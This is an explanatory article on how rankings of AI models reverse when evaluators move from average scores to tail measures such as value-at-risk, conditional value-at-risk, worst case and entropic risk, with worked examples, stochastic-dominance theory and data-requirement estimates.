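# When rankings of AI models reverse under different degrees of risk aversion

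## What it means to rank models by average, tail or worst case

A ranking of AI models orders them by a number that summarises each model's performance, usually an average. For example, a language model answers hundreds or thousands of test questions, a grader marks each answer, and the mean mark determines the model's rank. Engineers often compare controllers (programs that turn sensor readings into actions, such as steering a car) by their average penalty over simulated drives. An evaluator who worries about failures can instead average only the worst 5% of cases, or use the single worst case, and the order of the models may then change. A ranking reversal occurs when model A ranks above model B under one criterion and below it under another, on the same data.

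Take two models that each attempt the same ten tasks, with up to 100 points per task. Sorted from lowest to highest, their scores are:

- Model A: 5, 35, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, 100
- Model B: 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90

Model A averages 77 points, doing very well on eight tasks and badly on two. Model B averages 70, with mediocre scores throughout and none below 50. Model A is probably better for drafting emails that a person reads before sending, since the person can throw away the two bad drafts. For suggesting drug doses, many people would choose Model B. These choices reflect different degrees of risk aversion, which is how much more weight an evaluator gives to bad outcomes than to good ones of equal size.

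### What varies behind a score

Each of those lists is a small outcome distribution, which is the full spread of results a model produces. Results can vary for several reasons, and what a tail (the bad end of the distribution) means depends on why they vary.

The most familiar reason is that some test cases are harder than others. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, warn that an aggregate score can make a language model look broadly competent when its strengths and weaknesses are in different subdomains. The choice of cases matters as much as their difficulty. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines a behavioural tail by the model, the metric and the distribution of inputs together. A model therefore has no single tail, and its worst 5% of results can change with the mix of prompts even if the model stays the same.

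Language models also vary on one and the same prompt, because they normally pick each next word partly at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this from the variation between questions. Write $S$ for the score, $x$ for the question and $\epsilon$ for the random draw:

$$\operatorname{Var}[S] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[S]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[S]\big]$$

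The first term on the right, the data variance, measures how much the expected score varies from question to question. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much the score varies between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions.

Two models can have the same total variance but differ in how much of it is prediction variance and how much is data variance. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, while another always gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. Both fail 1% of the time, and with safe answers marked 1 and harmful ones 0, both have a total variance of 0.0099. All of it is prediction variance in the first model and data variance in the second. If an evaluator averages many answers to each prompt and then examines the worst 1% of prompts, those prompts will average 0.99 for the first model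 and 0 for the second, so only the second will look unusual. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, argue that safety evaluations have concentrated on which inputs cause harm and have neglected the tail of outputs for a given input. They point out that with billions of queries a day, even rare behaviour will occur.

Results also vary with the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of repeated training runs of small language models, the seed determines the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the training data. Running the same code with different seeds therefore produces different models. Unlike a tail over prompts, which describes one finished model, a tail over seeds describes the training recipe.

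Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) build this distinction into their metrics in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error from rewards. The researchers measure the tail across training runs separately from the tail across rollouts, which are repeated trials of a single trained policy. The tail across runs should matter a great deal to a company that retrains every month and releases whatever model results, but it matters little to a hospital that buys one finished model.

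Finally, the environment varies from one trip to the next. A car meets different weather and drivers, and a drone meets different gusts of wind. If the environment is a simulator, evaluators can fix its random seed to see how much of the spread comes from other sources. Readers can't interpret a claim about "the worst 5%" without knowing whether it refers to prompts, answers, training runs or trips.

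### The four measures

Let $X$ be a score where higher is better, and let $p$ be the tail fraction, which is the share of worst cases that the evaluator looks at, from 100% down towards 0. The formulas below use this convention, following *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024).

The **mean** is the expected score, $\operatorname{E}[X]$. For a list of scores, it is the sum divided by the number of scores, which is 77 for Model A.

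**Value-at-risk**, or VaR, marks the edge of the worst cases. It is a quantile, the lowest score $x$ such that at least a share $p$ of the results lie at or below it:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_p(X) = \inf\{x : \Pr(X \le x) \ge p\}$$

The worst 20% of ten results is two results, so Model A's VaR at 20% is its second-lowest score, 35. A well-known weakness of VaR is that it doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are. If Model A's lowest score fell from 5 to 0, its VaR at 20% would still be 35. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall* that this is because VaR, in finance, measures the *minimum* loss in the worst cases. They thought it strange that risk managers asked for this so often, when it is more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases.

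**Conditional value-at-risk**, or CVaR, answers the more natural question. It is the average outcome within the worst fraction $p$:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \frac{1}{p}\int_0^p \operatorname{VaR}_t(X)\,dt$$

To compute CVaR, the evaluator sorts the scores and averages the lowest share $p$ of them. For Model A at $p$ = 20%, this is (5 + 35) / 2 = 20. If the lowest score fell to 0, CVaR would fall to 17.5.

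With real data, the tail may include only part of a score. The worst 25% of ten results, for example, is two and a half results. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) gives an exact definition that in effect counts half of the third score, so Model A gets (5 + 35 + 40) / 2.5 = 32. A common shortcut averages every score at or below VaR, which can include too many scores when some are tied. Model A's fifth and sixth scores are both 90, so at a tail fraction of 50% the shortcut averages six scores instead of five and returns 64.2 instead of 59. On pass-or-fail benchmarks, almost all scores are tied. If a model fails one question in ten, its worst 20% is half failures and half passes, so its CVaR is 0.5, but the shortcut averages every score and returns the mean, 0.9.

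There is another way to write CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Converted from losses to scores, their formula is:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \max_s\left\{\, s - \frac{1}{p}\operatorname{E}\big[\max(s - X,\, 0)\big]\right\}$$

The maximum occurs at $s = \operatorname{VaR}_p(X)$. For Model A at 20%, $s$ is 35. Only one score is below 35, by 30 points, so the average shortfall over ten tasks is 3. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15, and 35 − 15 is 20 again. This formula is useful because a computer can search for the decision with the best CVaR without calculating VaR first.

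The **worst-case criterion** uses the lowest outcome, which is 5 for Model A. CVaR approaches this value as the tail fraction shrinks, and with ten scores it equals the lowest score at any tail fraction of 10% or less. The worst result in a test may not be the worst possible, and small tails take a lot of data to estimate. Control engineers often use "worst case" in another sense, described in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021). They specify a set of possible disturbances, such as all gusts up to a certain speed, and judge the controller by the most harmful one, without using probabilities.

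| Criterion (higher is better) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (tail fraction 100%) | 77 | 70 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 59 | 60 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 20 | 52.5 |
| VaR at 20% | 35 | 55 |
| Worst case | 5 | 50 |

Model A has lost its lead by the time the tail covers half the tasks. Acerbi and Tasche prove that a model's CVaR never rises as the tail fraction shrinks, but one model's CVaR can fall much faster than another's. Some pairs of models keep the same order at every tail fraction, a property economists call stochastic dominance.

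### One tail, two notations

Some papers write the same 5% tail as 0.05 and others as 0.95. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked with losses, where higher numbers are worse, and labelled the tail by the share of outcomes outside it, usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. *SHARP* (2026), a method for profiling social harm from language models, does the same, so its level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% of prompts. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) also uses measures where higher numbers are worse, but it labels the tail by its own size. A level of 0.99 is therefore extremely cautious in Rockafellar and Uryasev's notation but almost indifferent to risk in that of *Risk-Aware Robotics*.

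| Source | What the numbers measure | Good direction | Level for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitsure and colleagues | scores | high | 0.05 |
| Chan and colleagues | performance | high | 0.05 |
| Akella and colleagues | costs | low | 0.05 |
| Wang and Chapman | costs | low | 0.05 |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | losses | low | 0.95 |
| *SHARP* | log-risk | low | 0.95 |

A reader who mistook 0.95 for the tail fraction would average the lowest 95% of Model A's results and get 75.8, which is close to the mean. The correct figure, for the worst 5%, is 5. Switching between scores and losses also flips the sign and changes which end of the distribution is the bad tail, because the highest losses are the lowest scores.

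### From portfolios to robots and language models

Most of these tools come from finance. In the 1950s Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by weighing their mean return against its variance. Variance counts unexpectedly good results as risk just as much as unexpectedly bad ones, which can produce absurd rankings. In an example from Wang and Chapman, one option has a cost spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the other always costs 1.2. The first always costs less, but an evaluator who adds four times the variance to the mean scores the first at 1.33 and the second at 1.2, and so prefers the second.

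Banks later settled on VaR. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, then proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. CVaR has all four, but VaR lacks one because the VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. This flaw matters more to a bank that adds up the risks of its branches than to someone choosing between two models. For that choice, the stronger objection to VaR is that it does not reflect how bad the worst results are.

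Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula made CVaR practical to optimise at about the same time, and Acerbi and Tasche showed that CVaR is the same quantity as expected shortfall, which is also called tail value-at-risk or average value-at-risk. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) recount in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk in 2014. They wanted roboticists to adopt similar principles.

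According to Wang and Chapman, a 1994 paper by Matthias Heger introduced several risk measures to machine learning, including one that resembles VaR. Researchers have since used CVaR to evaluate reinforcement learning algorithms and language models.

### Three attitudes to risk

Wang and Chapman sort the work on autonomous systems into risk-neutral, risk-averse and worst-case approaches. Akella and colleagues call the middle group risk-aware.

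Risk-neutral evaluation uses the mean. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash *on average*. Ranking cars by crash rate is also risk-neutral, because the probability of a crash is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the car crashes and 0 when it does not. A scraped bumper counts as much as a fatal collision in a crash rate unless the evaluator also records severity.

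Worst-case evaluation is the other extreme. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. The approach has still served aerospace engineers very well. Wang and Chapman consider it suitable when engineers can confidently state the limits of the disturbances, those limits do not change, and the resulting controller is not too conservative to use.

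Risk-aware evaluation covers the range between the average and the worst case. CVaR is its most popular measure because changing the tail fraction moves it from one extreme to the other. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot crossing rubble, where a worst-case planner may find no acceptable path and a risk-neutral one may send the robot somewhere it gets stuck. The right tail fraction depends on the task, and so does the choice of what to measure. Wang and Chapman suggest that for a self-driving car on an ordinary trip, it may be enough to penalise the variance of its distance from the intended path. In a collision, the relevant measure may be the greatest acceleration its occupants undergo.

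## When a ranking must hold and when it can reverse

Evaluators with different degrees of risk aversion can still agree about which of two models is better. If one model's CVaR is at least as high as the other's at every tail fraction, they can choose that model without agreeing on a fraction. The ranking depends on the fraction if the two CVaR curves cross. The theory of stochastic dominance, which economists use to compare investments and incomes, gives the exact conditions.

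### First- and second-order dominance

Write $X$ and $Y$ for the scores of two models. The first model has first-order dominance over the second if it is at least as good at every quantile:

$$\operatorname{VaR}_p(X) \ge \operatorname{VaR}_p(Y) \quad \text{for all } 0 < p \le 1$$

For any target score, the dominating model is no more likely than the other to score at or below it. It doesn't have to win on every task, because each model's scores are sorted before they are compared. Suppose one model scores 10 and 90 on two tasks and another scores 80 and 5. The first model dominates because its lower score is higher than the other's lower score (10 versus 5) and its top score is higher than the other's top score (90 versus 80), even though the second model did far better on the first task.

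Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. The evaluator adds up the quantiles from the bottom, and the dominating model must be ahead or level at every stopping point:

$$\int_0^p \operatorname{VaR}_t(X)\,dt \;\ge\; \int_0^p \operatorname{VaR}_t(Y)\,dt \quad \text{for all } 0 < p \le 1$$

Each of these integrated quantiles is $p$ times the CVaR at $p$, so the condition compares the two models' CVaRs at every tail fraction. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2002), in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, proved that it is equivalent to an older definition, which uses the average shortfall below a target score $s$:

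$$\operatorname{E}[\max(s - X, 0)] \;\le\; \operatorname{E}[\max(s - Y, 0)] \quad \text{for all } s$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR connects the two. Multiplied by $p$, it becomes

$$p\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \max_s\left\{\,ps - \operatorname{E}[\max(s - X, 0)]\right\}$$

If a model has the smaller shortfall at every target, the expression in braces is larger for every $s$, and so is its maximum. A matching formula recovers the shortfalls from the CVaRs, which proves the converse.

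As the tail fraction shrinks, CVaR moves from the mean score to the worst score, so a model that dominates another has a mean and a worst score at least as high as the other's. A model with the higher mean but the lower worst score must lose its lead at some tail fraction.

Second-order dominance is a demanding standard because one terrible answer can stop an otherwise better model from dominating. *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions* (2025) relaxes it by requiring the inequality only over a chosen interval of tail fractions. An evaluator who is sure that the right fraction is between 1% and 20% can ignore fractions outside that range.

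### Why risk-averse evaluators agree

A utility function $u$ describes how much an evaluator values each score. It is increasing if higher scores are never worse, and concave if each extra point is worth no more than the one before. Economists usually represent risk aversion with a concave utility function.

*Stochastic dominance of sums of risks under dependence conditions* (2025) states the two standard theorems. One model first-order dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high for every increasing utility function $u$. It second-order dominates the other exactly when this is true for every increasing and concave $u$.

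The second theorem has a short proof that starts with capped scores. Let $\min(x, t)$ be the score $x$ capped at $t$. Because $\min(x, t) = t - \max(t - x, 0)$, a smaller average shortfall below $t$ means a higher average capped score. A model that second-order dominates another therefore has an average capped score at least as high as the other's for every cap $t$.

Capped scores are also the building blocks of concave utilities. *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR* (2026) proves that on a bounded scale starting at 0, any increasing concave utility with a finite, positive slope at 0 has the form

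$$u(x) = u(0) + u'(0)\int \min(x, t)\,\Pi(dt)$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of weights that add up to 1. For example, a utility that counts every point up to 50 in full and every later point at half value is the average of two capped scores, one with its cap at 50 and the other at 100. If a model is at least as good under every cap, it is at least as good under any weighted average of caps, so every such evaluator accepts it. In the other direction, each capped score is itself an increasing concave utility, so unanimous agreement implies dominance.

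A sensible evaluator's utility need not be concave. Suppose one model always scores 80 and another scores 60 or 90 with equal probability. The steady model second-order dominates, but someone who can use only answers scoring at least 85 should choose the variable one. That person's utility jumps from zero to full value at 85, so it never decreases as the score rises, but it is not concave. A ranking is guaranteed to hold for all evaluators of this kind only if one model first-order dominates the other.

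### One crossing, one reversal

A reversal between the mean and CVaR at some tail fraction requires CVaR curves that cross. How often they can cross depends on the quantiles. Define the running difference between two models as

$$G(p) = \int_0^p \big[\operatorname{VaR}_t(X) - \operatorname{VaR}_t(Y)\big]\,dt = p\,\big[\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) - \operatorname{CVaR}_p(Y)\big]$$

$G$ starts at 0, rises where $X$ has the higher quantile, and falls where $Y$ does. Its sign shows which model has the higher CVaR.

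Suppose the quantile curves cross once, with $Y$ higher among the bad outcomes and $X$ higher among the good ones. $G$ first falls below 0 and then only rises, so it can pass back through 0 at most once. If $X$ has the higher mean, $G$ ends above 0 and there is exactly one reversal. Otherwise $Y$ ranks at least as high as $X$ throughout and second-order dominates it. *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* (2017) proves this last result with the same kind of running total.

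Take a new pair of models. Model A scores 90 in 95% of cases and 20 in the other 5%, while Model B always scores 80. Their means are 86.5 and 80. For a tail fraction $a$ of at least 5%, the tail contains all of A's failures and enough of its successes to make up the rest:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_a(A) = \frac{0.05 \times 20 + (a - 0.05) \times 90}{a} = 90 - \frac{3.5}{a}$$

This equals 80 when $3.5/a = 10$, which gives a crossover level of 35%.

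| Tail fraction | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | VaR of A | VaR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (mean, for CVaR) | 86.5 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 50% | 83 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 35% | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 20% | 72.5 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 10% | 55 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

*Higher is better in every column.*

The crossover level rises with how often A fails and how badly. If A fails in a share $f$ of cases, its CVaR is $90 - 70f/a$ and the crossover is at $a = 7f$. Doubling the failure rate to 10% raises the crossover to 70%. If the failure rate stays at 5% but the failures score 0 instead of 20, the crossover is at 45%.

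Expected utility behaves in much the same way. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2023) restates a theorem that several economists and mathematicians proved between the 1960s and 1980s. Suppose two options have distributions that cross once, and the safer option has less probability on the lowest outcomes. If one evaluator prefers the safer option, every more risk-averse evaluator does too. A second evaluator is more risk-averse than the first if the second's utility is an increasing concave function of the first's. Becoming more risk-averse therefore never moves an evaluator from the safer option back to the riskier one.

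If the quantile curves cross $k$ times, the ranking can reverse at most $k$ times, because $G$ has $k + 1$ stretches on which it moves in one direction. It starts the first stretch at 0 and can pass through 0 at most once on each of the others. For example, suppose Model C scores 5, 10 and 100 on three equally common kinds of task, and Model D scores 0, 20 and 20. C has the better mean, 38.3 against 13.3, and the better worst case. An evaluator who checked only those two measures would miss that D does better over the worst two thirds, where it averages 10 and C averages 7.5. D leads for tail fractions between 50% and about 69%, and C leads on either side.

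### Value-at-risk against CVaR

At a tail fraction of 10%, an evaluator using VaR still ranks Model A first, by 90 to 80, but one using CVaR ranks Model B first, by 80 to 55. Half of A's worst 10% of results are failures, which lower its CVaR because CVaR is the average of that group. VaR is the score at the group's edge, which for A is an ordinary 90, so A's VaR doesn't fall until the tail fraction shrinks to 5%.

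If two models' quantile curves cross once, the CVaR ranking always switches to favor the safer model at a larger tail fraction than the VaR ranking does. The VaR ranking switches where the curves cross. The safer model's cumulative lead, which determines the CVaR ranking, is largest at that point, so the riskier model needs more of the distribution to make up the difference.

The shortcut of averaging every score at or below VaR would hide A's loss to B at 10%, because all of A's scores are at or below VaR and their average is 86.5.

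Ogryczak and Ruszczyński point out that ranking by a single quantile respects first-order dominance but can violate second-order dominance. If A's failure rate rises to 20%, its mean drops to 76, below B's 80. B then has the higher mean over every tail fraction, and every risk-averse evaluator, meaning one with an increasing concave utility, prefers it. Yet A still ranks higher on VaR at 25%, by 90 to 80.

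### Normally distributed scores

If scores follow a normal distribution, CVaR has a simple formula, one of several that *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) collects. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \mu - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $z_p$ is the point with a share $p$ of the standard normal distribution below it. The fraction $\varphi(z_p)/p$ is 0 at a tail fraction of 100%, about 0.80 at 50% and about 2.06 at 5%.

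Let Model E have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and let Model F have a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 5. Setting their CVaRs equal gives

$$\frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p} = \frac{80 - 78}{10 - 5} = 0.4$$

which holds at a tail fraction near 77%. E's two-point lead therefore disappears once an evaluator leaves out roughly the best quarter of results. For the worst 5%, E's CVaR is 59.4 and F's is 67.7. The VaR ranking changes much later, at about 34%, where both models have a quantile of 76.

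The cumulative distribution functions of two normal distributions with different standard deviations cross exactly once, so the ranking reverses at most once. If the model with the smaller standard deviation also has the higher mean, the ranking does not reverse. If the standard deviations are equal, the model with the higher mean is better at every quantile.

The formula is a poor substitute for data when failures are rare and severe. Model A from the earlier example has a mean of 86.5 and a standard deviation of about 15.3. With those numbers, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 55 for the worst 5%, when the true value is 20. It also puts the crossover with Model B at about 75% instead of 35%. The formula can therefore make a reversal appear too early while making the worst cases look much milder than they are.

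### Pass-or-fail results

Many benchmarks record only whether a model passed. If an evaluator pools one such result from each case, changing the degree of risk aversion can never reverse a ranking. To see why, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and let $q$ be the pass rate. The sorted results are a block of zeros followed by a block of ones, so

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1 - q}{p}\right)$$

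Raising $q$ never lowers this number at any tail fraction. A model with the higher pass rate is at least as good at every quantile, so it first-order dominates the other. Expected utility is $u(0) + q\,[u(1) - u(0)]$, which also rises with $q$ for any evaluator who prefers passing to failing. Nitsure and colleagues note that first-order dominance settles the choice for every utility-maximising evaluator who prefers larger outcomes, risk-averse or not.

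Models with different pass rates can tie on CVaR. Pass rates of 95% and 90% both give a CVaR of 0 over the worst 5% of cases, because every case in both tails is a failure. On pooled pass-or-fail data, CVaR can therefore fail to show a difference in the mean, but it cannot reverse the ranking.

A ranking can reverse only if failures differ in severity or outcomes are grouped. As an example of differing severity, suppose one model scores 0 in 5% of cases, another scores 40 in 10% of cases, and both otherwise score 100. The first model has the higher mean, 95 versus 94, but the second has the higher CVaR at tail fractions below about 8.3% because its failures, though more frequent, are milder.

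Grouping results can reverse a ranking even when no individual score changes. Suppose a test has 20 subjects of equal size, and one model passes every question in 19 subjects and none in the last, while another passes 90% in every subject. If all questions are pooled, the pass rates are 95% and 90%, and the first model does at least as well on average over any worst fraction of the outcomes. If each subject's pass rate counts as one outcome, the means are the same, but the worst 5% of subjects average 0 for the first model and 90% for the second. Grouping repeated answers to the same prompt has a similar effect. The evaluator has to decide whether clustered failures are worse than scattered ones, because pooling counts them equally.

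### Subtracting the standard deviation

Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean has the same flaw as penalising variance, because it can rank a model below one that it first-order dominates. Suppose one model always scores 50, while another scores 50 in 90% of cases and 100 in the remaining 10%. The second model is never worse, but its mean is 55 and its standard deviation is 15, so its adjusted score is 40, compared with 50 for the first model.

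Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, examined when such rules are safe. One remedy is to measure only deviations below the mean. The absolute semideviation is

$$\bar\delta_X = \operatorname{E}[\max(\mu_X - X, 0)]$$

They proved that if one model second-order dominates another, its mean minus its absolute semideviation is at least as high. The same is true of the standard semideviation, the square root of the average squared deviation below the mean. In the example, the better model has an absolute semideviation of 4.5, so it scores 50.5 and wins. The guarantee covers any weight on the semideviation up to 1. With a weight of 2, the model would score 46 and lose again. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 2001) extended the result to semideviations based on higher powers.

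Penalizing the standard deviation itself respects second-order dominance in some settings. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński showed that it does so for symmetric distributions at weights up to 1. More generally, weights up to $1/h$ are safe if no score is more than $h$ standard deviations above its model's mean. In the example, the perfect scores are three standard deviations above the mean, and the two models tie at 50 when the weight is one third. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński also cite a 1972 comparison of more than 900 randomly selected portfolios, in which mean–variance analysis and second-order dominance mostly made similar choices. The main difference was that mean–variance analysis kept some portfolios with low returns and low variance that dominance ruled out. The corresponding mistake in choosing an AI model would be to keep a consistently mediocre one.

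The absolute semideviation also has a weakness, because it can treat a rare, large loss the same as a frequent, small one. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński compare an option that gains or loses 20 with equal probability with one that has a 1% chance of gaining 1,000, a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise stays at 0. Both have a mean of 0 and an absolute semideviation of 10, so the rule ranks them equal, but their CVaRs over the worst 1% are −20 and −1,000. CVaR at a small tail fraction is therefore better for someone worried about rare disasters.

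### Tail averages and changes in the mix of cases

CVaR can also be read as a risk-neutral average under a worse mix of cases. Suppose a pessimist may reweight the test cases before taking the mean. No case may count for more than $1/p$ times its original weight, and the weights must still average 1. The lowest mean the pessimist can reach is CVaR:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_p(X) = \min_w\left\{\operatorname{E}[wX] \;:\; 0 \le w \le \tfrac{1}{p},\;\; \operatorname{E}[w] = 1\right\}$$

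To make the weighted mean as low as possible, the pessimist gives the lowest score as much weight as the cap allows, then the next lowest, and so on until the weight runs out. The weight runs out after a share $p$ of the cases, each with weight $1/p$, so the weighted mean is the ordinary average of the worst share $p$. *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance* (2024) includes the closely related fact that, for losses, no group of cases with the same total probability as the tail has a higher average loss than CVaR.

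For Model A, a tail fraction of 35% corresponds to a cap of about 2.86. Its failures could then make up 14.3% of cases instead of 5%, which would lower its mean to exactly 80. An evaluator can therefore use the crossover level to see how much the test may understate A's failures before B becomes the better choice on average. A team that thinks real users might hit A's weak spot three times as often as testers did should prefer B, even if the team is not averse to risk.

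If B has the higher CVaR at $p$, then B also has the higher mean under at least one mix of cases within the cap. One example is the mix within the cap that is worst for A, where A's mean equals A's CVaR and B's mean is at least B's CVaR, which is higher. This argument assumes that both models were tested on the same cases.

The converse fails. Dominance ensures that a ranking holds when an evaluator's attitude to risk changes, but not when the mix of tasks changes. In the earlier example, the model that scored 10 and 90 on two tasks dominated the one that scored 80 and 5, but the dominated model has the higher mean if the first task makes up more than about 55% of the work after deployment.

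Pease and Whitmeyer give a condition that covers every mix of cases. They state it for actions and states of the world, but it also applies to models and test cases. For any test case where the safer model wins and any where it loses, the safer model's scores in both must lie between the riskier model's two scores. Model B meets the condition, since 80 lies between 20 and 90. A risk-neutral evaluator prefers B when A fails in more than one case in seven. A more risk-averse evaluator never requires a higher failure rate to prefer B.

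Reweighting cannot invent new cases. If the test never included snow, no cap will make a driving controller's CVaR reflect its behaviour in snow.

### Coherent risk measures

The description of CVaR as a worst average belongs to a larger theory. Artzner and colleagues' four properties define a coherent risk measure. Akella and colleagues state them for costs, where high numbers are bad, with $\rho$ for the measure of risk:

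- Monotonicity: if $X \le X'$, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(X')$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(X + X') \le \rho(X) + \rho(X')$.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed cost $c$ raises the risk by exactly $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all costs by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.

Every coherent risk measure equals the highest mean loss over some set of alternative probability distributions. CVaR uses the set of distributions that make no outcome more than $1/p$ times as likely as it was originally.

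VaR is not subadditive, which means the VaR of a whole system can exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs. Suppose a robot has two independent parts, each with a 4% chance of a fault that costs 100. At a tail fraction of 5%, each part has a VaR of 0, because its chance of a fault is below 5%. The chance of at least one fault is 7.84%, so the whole robot has a VaR of 100. An engineer who approved each part by its VaR would therefore have approved a robot that fails the same check. With CVaR, each part has a risk of 80 and the whole robot has a risk of 103.2, which is less than the sum of 160.

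Subtracting the standard deviation breaks monotonicity, as in the example of the model with occasional perfect scores. *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2009) proposes a monotone version of mean–variance preferences. It matches the original wherever the original is monotone and is the best monotone approximation to it elsewhere.

### Exponential utility and entropic risk

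Some evaluators vary risk aversion through the shape of a utility curve instead of a tail fraction. The usual choice is exponential utility, $u(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more risk aversion. Converting the expected utility back into points gives the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed score that the evaluator would accept in place of the uncertain one:

$$C_\lambda(X) = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \operatorname{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big]$$

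Applied to costs with the sign changed, this measure is called entropic risk. It approaches the mean as $\lambda$ approaches 0 and the worst case as $\lambda$ grows. Good results have less influence as $\lambda$ grows, but unlike CVaR, entropic risk never ignores them completely.

Models A and B swap places at a $\lambda$ of about 0.029 per point, and models E and F at about 0.053. At the first value, a small gain is worth about 5.8 times as much at a score of 20 as at a score of 80. Some people may find this ratio easier to judge than a tail fraction. For normal distributions, the certainty equivalent is $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2/2$, so subtracting a multiple of the variance is justified in that case.

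Under exponential utility, rescaling scores from 0–100 to 0–1 without multiplying $\lambda$ by 100 makes the evaluator much less risk-averse and can change the ranking, because entropic risk lacks positive homogeneity. The same rescaling does not change a CVaR ranking at a given tail fraction.

*Entropic value-at-risk* is a coherent alternative, which Akella and colleagues describe alongside VaR and CVaR. Converted to scores, it is

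$$\operatorname{EVaR}_p(X) = \sup_{\lambda > 0}\left\{C_\lambda(X) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{p}\right\}$$

Entropic VaR, like CVaR, is the worst mean over a set of alternative distributions. It limits their relative entropy, a measure of how far they depart from the original, to $\ln(1/p)$, whereas CVaR caps the weight of each case. Entropic VaR is always at least as pessimistic as CVaR. At a level of 10%, Model A has a VaR of 90, a CVaR of 55 and an entropic VaR of about 28. The ranking of A and B changes at a level of about 5% under VaR, 35% under CVaR and 94% under entropic VaR, so the same level can represent very different degrees of risk aversion under different measures.

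When two distributions cross at most once, a single exponential utility can sometimes be enough to tell which model a person prefers, even if nobody has measured their exact utility curve. *Simplifying the Choice between Uncertain Prospects Where Preference is Nonlinear* identifies such situations. If an evaluator with exponential utility prefers the safer model, anyone more risk-averse will too.

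With more crossings, trying every value of $\lambda$ can miss a reversal that CVaR reveals. Every exponential evaluator, however risk-averse, prefers Model C to Model D, yet D has the higher CVaR over the worst two thirds. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows that if one bounded outcome has a strictly higher mean, worst case and exponential certainty equivalent at every positive $\lambda$ than another, then adding some independent random noise to both makes the first second-order dominate the second. Without that noise, the evaluator still has to compare the CVaR curves.

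## How much data it takes to show a reversal

To demonstrate a reversal, an evaluator has to show that one model is better on average and the other is better in the tail. The second part usually takes much more data. *SHARP* profiles models on 901 prompts, so its worst 5% contains only about 45 prompts. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) expresses the error of a CVaR estimate in terms of this smaller number, the sample size multiplied by the tail fraction.

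### Why tail averages are noisier

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For a mean over $n$ independent cases, it is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For CVaR at tail fraction $p$, it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p\sqrt{n}}\,\operatorname{SD}\big[\max(s - X,\,0)\big], \qquad s = \operatorname{VaR}_p(X)$$

Only the worst cases contribute a shortfall below $s$, and dividing by $p$ magnifies their noise.

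How much more data a tail average needs than the mean depends on the distribution. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on investment systems, calculates the standard errors for smooth distributions. The standard error is 1.17 times that of the mean for the worst half of cases, 1.43 times for the worst quarter and 2.47 times for the worst 5%. Estimating the average of the worst 5% as precisely as the mean therefore takes about six times as much data. The factor is less than 20, even though only one score in 20 falls in that tail, because the estimator uses all the scores to locate the tail's edge.

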